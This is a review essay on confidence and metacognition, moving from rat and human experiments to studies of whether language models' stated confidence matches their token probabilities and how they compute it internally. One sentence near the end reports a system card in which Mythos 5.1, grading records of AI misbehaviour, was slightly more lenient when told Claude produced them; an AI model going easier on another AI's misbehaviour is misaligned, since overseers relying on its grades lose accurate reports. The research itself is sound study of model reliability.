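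Ten rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to one of two ports to indicate which odour was stronger. If a rat chose correctly, water arrived after an unpredictable delay of between half a second and eight seconds. If it chose wrongly, nothing happened, and the rat had to decide when to give up and start another trial. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to see how long a rat would wait when it was right.

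A rat that is more confident in its choice should wait longer for water. The longer it waits without getting any, the less likely it is that the choice was correct, and the rat should leave once that probability is so low that a new trial is worth more. In the model used by Lak and colleagues, the odds that the choice was correct shrink by a factor of e every 1.5 seconds. Suppose the rat should leave when the probability falls to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A rat that starts 90% confident, with odds of 9 to 1, should wait 1.5 × ln(81), or about 6.6 seconds, while one that starts 60% confident should wait 1.5 × ln(13.5), or about 3.9 seconds.

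The rats' behaviour matched the model well. They were more accurate on the trials where they waited longer, even among equally difficult mixtures. As the mixtures became easier to tell apart, they waited longer after correct choices and gave up sooner after errors. Adam Kepecs's laboratory had reported in 2008 that rats' willingness to wait followed confidence, but that version of the task showed only whether they stayed or restarted. The laboratory also found neurons with the signature of confidence in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to predict rewards. Masset, Ott and colleagues later found that these signals generalise across senses and behaviours (*Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*).

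Lak and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats with a drug. The rats chose as accurately as before and waited just as long on average, but they waited less after correct choices and more after errors than usual. The drug seems to have made their confidence worse at distinguishing correct choices from errors, without changing its average level or their accuracy. In three other rats, the drug missed the region and changed neither their choices nor their pattern of waiting.

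The sample was only four rats, but the result is direct evidence that confidence can get worse while accuracy doesn't. It doesn't show that the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence, and Lak and colleagues think it more likely that sensory regions compute choice and confidence together and pass the result on. In that case, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex would prevent the rat from using its confidence, and the first-order account could still be right about where confidence comes from.

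### Recognising one's own error

Someone who presses the wrong key often knows it at once, which is a problem for the simplest first-order account. On that account, people press the key that the evidence favours, so their confidence after a choice between two options could never fall below 50%. They could feel that they had guessed, but not that they had probably made a mistake.

One explanation is that a person might respond before the brain has finished processing what they saw, and the remaining evidence could then change their mind. But the brain's electrical activity shows a response to errors around the time of the key press, which may be too soon for this explanation to cover every case.

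Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, propose a second-order account in which one sample of evidence drives the choice and another, related sample informs confidence. They compare this to watching someone else perform a task. If a friend and I both glimpse a bird and my friend calls it a hawk, I can judge whether they are right from my own glimpse and what I know about their eyesight. Similarly, the brain treats its own action as the work of a decision system it can't observe directly, and infers how likely that system is to be right.

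For example, suppose that dots can move left or right, and that each sample of evidence averages −1 for left and +1 for right, with noise of standard deviation 1. The dots move right, but the sample that determines the choice is −0.2, so the person answers "left". On a first-order account, they have only that sample, so they are 60% confident in the wrong answer. On a second-order account, they also have a confidence sample, which might be +1.5. For simplicity, assume that the noise in the two samples is unrelated.

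The confidence sample favours "right" by about 20 to 1. The person's answer is evidence for "left", because their answers are correct 84% of the time, which gives odds of about 5.3 to 1. Together, these give odds of about 3.8 to 1 in favour of "right", so the person is only 21% confident in "left" and realises that they have probably made an error. The more correlated the noise in the two samples is, the fewer errors the person can detect. If the samples are identical, the second-order model becomes the first-order one.

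Because an action counts as evidence in this model, people should be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones after responding than before. This happened in an experiment where participants judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Their confidence ratings distinguished right judgments from wrong ones better when they gave them after the judgment. Fleming and Daw learned of the data only after making the prediction, which makes the result more persuasive. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* also supports the idea that people use their own actions when they judge their confidence.

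The model can also explain miscalibration. People can combine their two samples properly only if they know how noisy the samples are. If they overestimate how reliable their choices are, they will be overconfident even when the evidence and the choices stay the same.

However, the signature of statistical decision confidence can't show which account is right, because Fleming and Daw's simulations produce it under both, and also when new evidence arrives after the decision. The second-order model also includes the other two as special cases, so it can fit almost anything they can. Its strongest support comes from findings that the simpler models rule out, such as fast error detection and the effect of actions on confidence.

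### Damage and stimulation in people

People with brain damage can lose some insight into their memory while keeping the memory itself. Fleming and Dolan describe a study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. The patients recognised as many answers as other people with amnesia, but their feelings of knowing predicted recognition less accurately. Patients with damage near the midline of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also had less accurate feelings of knowing, but they could still judge their confidence in answers they had already given. Damage to the sides of the prefrontal cortex mostly had the opposite effect. Feelings of knowing and confidence in a completed answer therefore seem to depend partly on different regions.

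Studies of healthy people also support the separation. Researchers need to hold accuracy steady in these studies because insight, or how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, tends to improve with performance. In one experiment that Fleming and Dolan review, a computer adjusted the difficulty until everyone was correct about 71% of the time, and people's insight still differed considerably. In another experiment, people with good insight on one visual task tended to have good insight on a second (a correlation of 0.71), although their performance on the two tasks was almost unrelated (0.05).

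People can also correct for errors they don't consciously notice. Skilled typists adjust slightly after a mistake even when they are unaware of it, but they accept the blame for mistakes that an experimenter has secretly added on the screen. Their finger movements and their explicit judgements seem to respond to different signals. The mismatch is more extreme in blindsight, where people with damage to the visual cortex can identify some stimuli much better than chance and yet have little idea whether they were right.

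Brain stimulation can test causal claims in healthy people. In 2010 Rounis and colleagues applied repeated magnetic pulses to both sides of the prefrontal cortex. Fleming and Dolan report that the stimulation made people's judgements of their own perception less accurate but left their performance on the task unchanged. If this result is right, it is hard to explain with a single signal that supports both the task and the judgements.

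This finding is uncertain, because Bor and colleagues tried to replicate the experiment in 2017 and found no such impairment. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied in 2018 that changes to the procedure could have hidden a real effect. The dispute is partly about which participants to exclude for poor data, and larger samples would settle it better than further reanalysis.

*Accuracy and Confidence of Visual Short-Term Memory Do Not Go Hand-In-Hand* (Bona and Silvanto, 2014) describes two experiments in which confidence could fall without a loss of accuracy. People remembered the tilt of a striped pattern and then rated their confidence from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, with 32 students, a second pattern sometimes appeared during the delay. It made memory less accurate only when its tilt differed from the first by 40 degrees, but it lowered confidence even when the two patterns were identical.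 In the second, 15 students received a weak electrical current over the right prefrontal cortex for 20 minutes in one session and a sham treatment in another. The current lowered their confidence without affecting their accuracy.

This is weaker evidence for a second-order account than it may seem, because the current made people less confident in general, which could happen if it changed how they translated an unchanged signal into a number. Someone who subtracts one from every rating out of modesty will also change their confidence without changing their accuracy. The rat and magnetic-pulse experiments are more informative because they made confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

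Aurelio Cortese and colleagues reported in 2016 that they could raise or lower people's confidence with neurofeedback. They first trained a computer program to recognise patterns of activity in the frontal and parietal cortex that accompany high and low confidence. Volunteers then lay in a scanner and tried to earn a reward by changing their brain activity, without knowing what the target pattern represented. After practising the high-confidence pattern, they became more confident in their judgements of moving dots, but no more accurate. The study was small, and it too showed a shift in the general level of confidence. But it is evidence against the idea that people's confidence changed only because they had guessed what the researchers wanted.

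### Ignoring the evidence against a choice

Confidence may also differ from accuracy because people give too little weight to evidence against the answer they chose. Psychologists call this a decision-congruent evidence bias. Suppose that one observer has 20 units of evidence for a face and 10 for a house, and another has 12 and 2. If the difference between the two amounts determines the choice, both observers should be equally likely to answer "face". But the first will be more confident if confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen answer.

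Megan Peters and colleagues looked for this bias in the brain in 2017. They asked epilepsy patients, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, to tell faces from houses. The patients' choices reflected the balance of evidence for the two answers, but their confidence depended mostly on the evidence for the answer they had chosen. The brain seems to have used the contrary evidence to decide, then largely neglected it when judging confidence.

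Confidence can change while accuracy does not, even without a separate system for confidence. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) explains such biases by how competing neurons in a decision circuit suppress each other. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* argues that the biases can be reasonable. In that study, an artificial neural network came to represent choices and confidence with a single variable, much as the parietal neurons in Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys did. In *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) also reproduced several known mismatches between confidence and accuracy with a model that reasons correctly from incomplete knowledge. An observer who makes good use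 of what they know can therefore look biased to a researcher who knows exactly how the stimuli were made.

Laura Geurts and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2022 that confidence follows a probability computed in the brain. People viewed striped patterns in a scanner, reported each pattern's tilt and rated their confidence. From activity in the visual cortex, the researchers estimated how precisely the brain represented the tilt on each trial. People were more confident when this representation was more precise, even though the patterns were equally clear. Their confidence seems to have followed the quality of their internal evidence, as the statistical definition requires. But this result is a correlation across trials, and it is compatible with the bias that Peters and colleagues found, because the brain could represent uncertainty well and still report it selectively.

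## Does a model's stated confidence match its internal probabilities?

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computers can read the probability it assigned to an answer and compare it with the confidence it states. This kind of comparison is harder in neuroscience, because researchers can only estimate certainty from recordings of a small part of the brain.

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of the token "True". Like stated confidence, this measure, called P(True), relies on asking the model for a judgement, but the result comes from the token probabilities instead of the text. They found that P(True) was mostly a good guide to whether the answer was correct.

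In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues reported that some assistant models' stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling their answers. This was useful because companies that sell access to models often hide the token probabilities. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* recounts two later studies that disagreed. Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that sampling agreement did better than stated confidence.

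These studies compared how well each signal predicts whether an answer is right. Whether the signals match each other is a separate question, because two signals can both be fairly good predictors and still disagree about many individual answers.

### Thirty models and three measures

Zhang and colleagues compared the signals in 30 openly available models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of their ten tasks had fixed options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. On these tasks they took three measurements:

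- The correlation shows whether stated confidence and answer probability rise and fall together from one question to the next.
- The distance shows how far apart the two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The ECE shows how far stated confidence is from the share of answers that are right.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose its answer probabilities for three questions are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it states confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The correlation is perfect, but the stated numbers are 0.2 too high on average. Now suppose it states 0.9 every time while its probabilities vary between 0.88 and 0.92. Its stated confidence is always within 0.02 of the probability, but it doesn't show which answers are more probable.

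The average correlation was 0.135, so a linear fit to one signal explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, differed somewhat from instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to act as assistants.

| Average over models | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with answer probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance from answer probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
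| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in ECE is much too large to be due to chance, so instruction tuning seems to make stated confidence a worse guide to how often the model is right. The other two differences are borderline, so it isn't clear whether instruction tuning also changes how well stated confidence matches the model's internal probabilities.

Averaging can make the two signals appear to match much better than they do on individual answers. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each signal over all the questions in a task and compared those averages across models, tasks and prompts, the correlation rose to 0.48. But much of this correlation arises because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher values of both signals than base models. Among instruction-tuned models, the correlation between the averages was about zero. The lower figure of 0.135 is more relevant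 to someone deciding whether to check a particular answer, because they need the signals to match on that answer.

A model's stated confidence may be related to its internal probabilities even when the correlation between them is low. Instruction-tuned models often assign probabilities close to 1 and also state high confidence, and so little variation can weaken the correlation. In a regression, the spread and average of the two measures, together with details of the model and the task, accounted for about half of the variation in the correlations. The spread and average mattered more than the model's family, version or type.

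The abstract also reports that the match improves on easier items, but the evidence is thin. Across the eight tasks, the estimated effect of difficulty was too uncertain to show whether it was positive or negative. One exception was a task about humorous misspellings of names. The models did badly on it, although their stated confidence matched their internal probabilities relatively well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stated confidence might follow how familiar a name looks. That would resemble Reder's arithmetic experiments, in which familiar numbers made people feel that they knew an answer they had never learned.

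Changing the prompt did little to align stated confidence with answer probability. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks at the start of the prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its relationship with answer probability. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer made no significant difference. Asking the models to state their confidence had little effect on their answer probabilities.

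### A channel that loses information

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, one that passes on only part of the information that enters it. If a model's answer probabilities on four questions are 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.99 and it writes "9 out of 10" each time, readers can't recover the order of the probabilities from its reports. If it writes 7, 8, 9 and 10 instead, the reports preserve the order, but they could still be badly calibrated, for instance if only half of the answers are right.

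More varied ratings help with ranking but don't guarantee calibration. In the regression, the ratings of models that varied them more were more strongly correlated with answer probability, but also further from it.

In practice, the ratings vary very little. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to rate its confidence in each label. It used only eight values in the whole dataset: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its ratings were 95%. On three other datasets it used 11 or 12 values, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings showed the same pattern.

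This clustering limits where a user can set a cut-off. If the user sets aside the least confident 23.6% of the film-review labels, 97.9% of the remaining ones are right. A user who wants at least 98% must move to the next value on the scale, which means setting aside 39.7% of the labels and raises accuracy to 98.7%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of the lost detail from the probabilities of the digits. Suppose a model writes "95", having given the tens digit a 0.7 probability of being 9 and a 0.3 probability of being 8, and was certain of the 5. The average tens digit is 8.7, so the adjusted confidence is 87 + 5 = 92%. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 distinct values instead of eight, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the labels.

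However, the adjustment raised the average AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670. If rounding were the main reason stated confidence ranks answers poorly, undoing it should have helped more. Most of the missing information apparently wasn't in the digit probabilities either, at least for this model and these four datasets.

Not every model's ratings are this coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o gave round numbers every time on one test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 18% of the time. Some evidence also suggests that finer ratings are useful. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 replies to each question from GPT-4.1-nano and took a majority vote, which was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting the replies by stated confidence raised this to 75.3% when the model used one of three phrases, from "uncertain" to "very confident", and to 78.3%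 when it gave a score from 0 to 10. This was a small test of one model, and the prompt differed between the three methods, so some of the gain may have come from better answers rather than better weights.

### Answer probability depends on the wording

Answer probability, which the comparison has so far treated as fixed, also varies. A model's probabilities apply to the next token of a particular text, so they depend on how the model would phrase its reply as well as on which answer it favours.

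Suppose someone asks an assistant model for the capital of Australia. It might reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with probability 0.85 and simply "Canberra" with probability 0.12. A researcher who measures the probability that the reply starts with "Canberra" gets 0.12, although 97% of the replies would name Canberra. An instruction to reply with the name alone might raise the figure to 0.97 without giving the model any new information about Australia.

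*Same Answer, Different Confidence* measures how much this matters. The researchers asked five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions from four datasets. For each question, the model gave its best guess and the probability that it was correct. There were 20 combinations of model and dataset, with at least 734 answers in each. The researchers kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the probability the model assigned to the answer after different prompts, averaging over its tokens so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage.

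| Signal, averaged over the 20 combinations | Mean value | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Answer probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | not given | 0.702 | 0.433 |

On average, stated confidence was better than answer probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones when the researchers measured that probability after the bare question, but worse when they measured it after the prompt that had produced the answer. The answers and stated confidence were the same in both comparisons. Which measure did better clearly changed between prompts in 8 of the 20 combinations for ranking, and also in 8 for expected calibration error (ECE). But average ECE favoured answer probability by about the same amount under both prompts.

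Most of the shift in ranking came from the instruction. When the researchers asked only for a short guess and didn't mention confidence, the advantage of stated confidence disappeared. This fits the explanation about phrasing, since a model told to be brief has fewer ways to word its reply. These results make the disagreement between earlier studies hard to interpret, as some of those studies do not report where they measured the probabilities.

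The same problem probably doesn't entirely undermine the 0.135 from Zhang and colleagues. Their main tasks had fixed options, and they compared only the probabilities of those options, which removes most of the variation in wording. When the models in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* chose from lettered options, changing the prompt affected ranking much less and never changed which signal was better.

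Fixed options don't solve every problem with answer probability, because a model can spread its probability over several correct answers. If asked to name any French city, it might give "Paris" and "Lyon" a probability of about a half each, though both are right. When the question is about chance, a model can instead put too much probability on one outcome. Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as a request to roll a six-sided die. Every reply was a possible outcome, but the token probabilities consistently differed from the true odds. For example, a model could have a 90% probability of writing "4" even though a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on it.

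Answer probabilities can also be poorly calibrated, even on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on a standard test of academic knowledge, measuring calibration over all four options for each question. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned models, even though the tuned models answered more questions correctly. The tuned models' average ECE rose to 0.22 when the researchers put the questions in their usual chat format.

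If a base model's stated confidence perfectly matched its answer probabilities, the percentages it gave might be fairly well calibrated. A perfect match in a tuned model could simply reproduce the overconfidence of its probabilities.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence depends on who gave the answer. In a chat, some turns are labelled as the user's and others as the model's. The researchers put a multiple-choice answer in either the user's turn or the model's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this with all four options, so the model's turn often contained an answer the model would not have chosen.

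The models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage, 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high", and 16 points for P(True). The difference varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also more confident when the answer was in its own turn, by 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

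These ratings were inflated. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the type of rating, the totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's.

This result is surprising because language models often defer to the people they talk to. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had reason to give it. Fleming and Daw offer a similar account of people, in which a person's own action counts as evidence about what is true. This rule is reasonable for anyone whose answers are usually right, but it misled the models here because the researchers had chosen the answers.

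The two prompts also differed slightly in wording. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which might explain some of the difference. Still, calibration was better in nearly every comparison when the answer was in the user's turn, and moving it there requires no access to the model's internals.

Models may also favour their own answers when they aren't told where the answers came from. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, models that had got a question wrong gave their own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. The researchers think this may be because the model agrees with the content, not because it recognises the answer as its own.

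In the same experiment, the models gave correct answers only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. The two received equal confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. The models could reject absurd answers, giving an average of 18% confidence to answers taken from unrelated questions. But when the researchers replaced one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form, confidence rose by 11.4 points, about twice the difference between correct and plausible wrong answers.

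Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a related test on a more recent system. Mythos 5.1 graded records of bad behaviour by AI systems, and was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude had produced them. Grading behaviour is a different task from rating confidence in an answer, so this small difference doesn't show that the larger bias has gone away.

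### Where stated confidence does better

Stated confidence can still help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. Each model gave an answer with a confidence rating, then answered the question three more times so that the researchers could measure agreement. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Stated confidence was also well calibrated, with an ECE below 0.05 for both models.

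These numbers rest on very few errors, nine for DeepSeek and eight for Sonnet after the researchers dropped one disputed question, so reclassifying one or two could change the result considerably. The researchers checked every answer that the automatic marking had called wrong and reclassified seven as right. But they don't report checking the answers marked right, so some confident errors may have been counted as correct.

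The ratings also depended on the phrasing of the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked the models to rate the same answers again in different but equivalent words, between 4% and 9% of the ratings crossed a threshold of 80%. A user who checks every answer rated below 80% would therefore check a different set of answers depending on the wording.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found a similar ordering on larger datasets (the film-review set alone has nearly 900 sentences), though all the signals were weaker. Averaged over the four datasets, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.623 for answer probability and 0.573 for agreement among four replies. Stated confidence also had the lowest ECE of the three. This is fairly direct support, from a newer model, for what Tian and colleagues reported.

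Agreement did badly partly because it is a coarse measure. With three comparison replies, it can take only four values, and most answers to easy questions get the highest one, so right and wrong answers often tie. Drawing more replies gives a finer scale but takes more compute, and earlier work cited by Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the benefit levels off quickly.

More replies can't fix errors that the model makes consistently. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra replies repeated the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Koriat's account of human confidence predicts the same kind of failure.

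A model's stated confidence can predict correctness better than its answer probability does, even when the two match poorly, because each can carry information that the other lacks. When that happens, combining signals should help. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from averaging stated confidence with agreement, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

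Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and registered their main analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from the law school admission test, and most were too cautious on easy ones, such as science trivia. People show the same pattern, and even an observer who reasons well may show it if they can't tell how hard each question is.

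One of their tests comes unusually close to measuring evidential confidence. The researchers told the model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the correct probability for each guess from US government life tables, so they didn't have to infer it from a record of right and wrong answers.

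The models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had a 54.2% chance of being within the range on average and stated 53.5%. The ordinary chat models guessed almost as well, at 52.8%, but stated 66.5%. Claude Haiku 3 had the largest gap, stating 79.8% when the correct figure was 53.0%. As in the rat and brain-stimulation experiments, confidence differed much more than performance did. Several of the chat models were older or smaller, though, so reasoning may not be the only cause. There were also errors at the extremes that don't show in these averages. When the guess had to be within one year, the 11 models stated 34.2% on average, but the correct figure was 9.6%.

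*Beyond Confidence* (2026) provides further evidence that difficulty matters. On its standard tasks, average confidence minus accuracy ranged across 12 models from −2.5 points for a Claude model to 41 points for a small Qwen model. On its hard tasks, all 12 were overconfident, by 20 to 63 points. The form of the question mattered here too. On the standard tasks, all 12 models gave lower estimates of success when they assessed their ability instead of their confidence, and these estimates were usually more accurate.

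Laboratories' own documents don't always include a calibration figure. Anthropic's system card, published in September 2026, describes a test of factual knowledge in which Mythos 5.1 could answer or abstain. Its net score, the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly, was 0.57. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Abstaining instead of answering incorrectly raises the net score, but the score doesn't measure calibration. A model could get 0.57 with 70% right and 13% wrong, or with 60% right and 3% wrong, and neither result would show how sure it was of its answers.

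Outside researchers' published calibration figures for other models from 2026 depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy on Sánchez's chart quiz, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident about Khaitan and colleagues' open conjectures. A calibration figure is therefore of little use unless readers know which questions the model answered and how the researchers asked for its confidence.

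## How do answer probabilities and stated confidence arise inside a model?

Answer probability and stated confidence often disagree, and comparing their values doesn't explain why. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the computation that produces each. As a model processes text, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in successive layers. A mechanism called attention lets each token's activations take in information from earlier tokens, but not later ones. To find information in the activations, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts something from them, such as whether an answer is right. The probe does this by finding a direction, a weighted combination of the numbers that varies with that information. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations to see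 how the model's behaviour changes.

### Answer probabilities as a measure of evidence

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. When there are only two possible answers, the gap between their logits determines both the choice and its probability. A gap of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. The gap might reflect how strongly the evidence favours the answer, or it might reflect a cruder preference that irrelevant features also influence.

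Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, looked for the signatures of statistical decision confidence, the probability that a choice is right given the internal evidence. Their tasks resembled those that neuroscientists give to animals. The models judged which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round.

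A monkey that sees the same dots twice may respond differently because its brain is noisy. The models that the researchers ran themselves compute identical logits whenever they process the same image, so the researchers introduced variation by making many images with equally strong evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the exact positions of the circles.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap grew steadily as the evidence got stronger. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger gap were more likely to be right. With stronger evidence, the gap grew on correct answers and shrank on errors, which is the least obvious signature of statistical decision confidence. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 mostly showed the same pattern, except that the gap on errors stayed flat for Gemma 3 12B on the contrast task.

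The signatures also appeared in a test of memory, in which Qwen compared the populations of 50,000 pairs of cities and was right only 61.8% of the time. The difference in population predicted its choices poorly, presumably because its information was better for some cities than others. But the size of the gap still predicted which answers were right among equally difficult pairs, and the gap grew on correct answers and shrank on errors as the difference in population increased.

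The pattern did not hold when models answered questions about several objects in blurred pictures, such as whether two groups contained the same number. The gap still helped predict which answers were right, but as the pictures became clearer, the gap on errors stayed flat or grew.

This result doesn't show that the models weighed the evidence badly. Higher contrast on the right is evidence for "right", but blur removes information without favouring either answer. Predicting that the gap will shrink on errors requires knowing how the picture affects the evidence inside the model, and nobody knows that for blur.

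Even the results from simple tasks can't show that a quantity is a probability, because any quantity that rises and falls with the evidence would produce the same signatures. Kumaran and colleagues had to rescale the gaps to make them match accuracy. To tell a probability from raw evidence, they would need to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. A given probability should correspond to the same accuracy however reliable the evidence is, while a given amount of raw evidence should correspond to lower accuracy when the evidence is less reliable. The answer probabilities in these tasks contain the information needed for evidential confidence, but they may not express it on the right scale.

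### Computed on request or stored in advance?

Stated confidence takes an extra step, because the model produces it after the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compared two hypotheses about when the model computes it. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it later.

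Researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then gave it each question again with its answer. The rest of the prompt contained a line break, instructions to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon, after which the model wrote its choice. The model can attend only to earlier text, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the instructions. If those activations already contain a confidence judgement, the model must have made it before reading the request. However, the prompt began by announcing an answer the model had given earlier, which might itself encourage an evaluation.

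In the first test, which used steering, the researchers subtracted the average activations for 25 low-confidence answers from those for 25 high-confidence ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference couldn't simply reflect correctness. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Of the model's 62 layers, steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. It had no effect at the token just after the line break. Because steering worked in earlier layers at the line break than at the colon, the results suggest that confidence is present at the line break first and reaches the colon later.

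In the second test, called patching, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, and stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

The activations at the line break might encode the answer itself instead of an evaluation of it, so the researchers also swapped them between questions. Replacing a high-confidence question's line-break activations with those from a low-confidence question lowered stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, which controlled for the disruption that any foreign activations might cause. This is strong evidence that the line-break activations encode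 confidence as well as the answer's content.

Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular positions to trace the route. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control | none |
| Final colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
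| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, then to the final colon. The model doesn't seem to evaluate the answer afresh at the colon.

The route is less clear with the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon. Blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, probably because the information can travel through the tokens in between. Stopping every later position from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break could read it. Other positions must therefore contribute, and some of them come after the instructions, so the model may do part of the evaluation when asked for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored evaluation as the dominant route and allow for others.

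The line break also played this role in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, erasing the information at the line break did not change stated confidence, although patching and swapping there still did. The model's written reasoning probably contained the same information, so it could still reach the final colon from there.

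### Is the stored evaluation second-order?

On a first-order account, stated confidence comes from the same signal that produced the answer, so answer probability should predict it well. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the position that produces the first token of the answer had no effect on stated confidence. They concluded that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question, as people do on Fleming and Daw's second-order account.

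In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B judge whether its own answers were right. It accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject (an AUROC of 0.74), but answer probability did not (0.48).

The researchers also argue that a first-order system couldn't detect its errors at all. That is true of the simplest first-order account when there are only two options, but a trivia question has many possible answers, and even the most likely one might have a probability of only 20%. A first-order system could reasonably reject that answer, so the finding about which errors Gemma rejected is better evidence than the general argument.

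The 10% figure may also understate the role of the signal that produced the answer. Answer probability varies with wording, so it is a noisy measure of how strongly the model favours the answer, and that noise could account for some of the unexplained variance in stated confidence. The null result at the position before the answer makes noise less likely to be the whole explanation.

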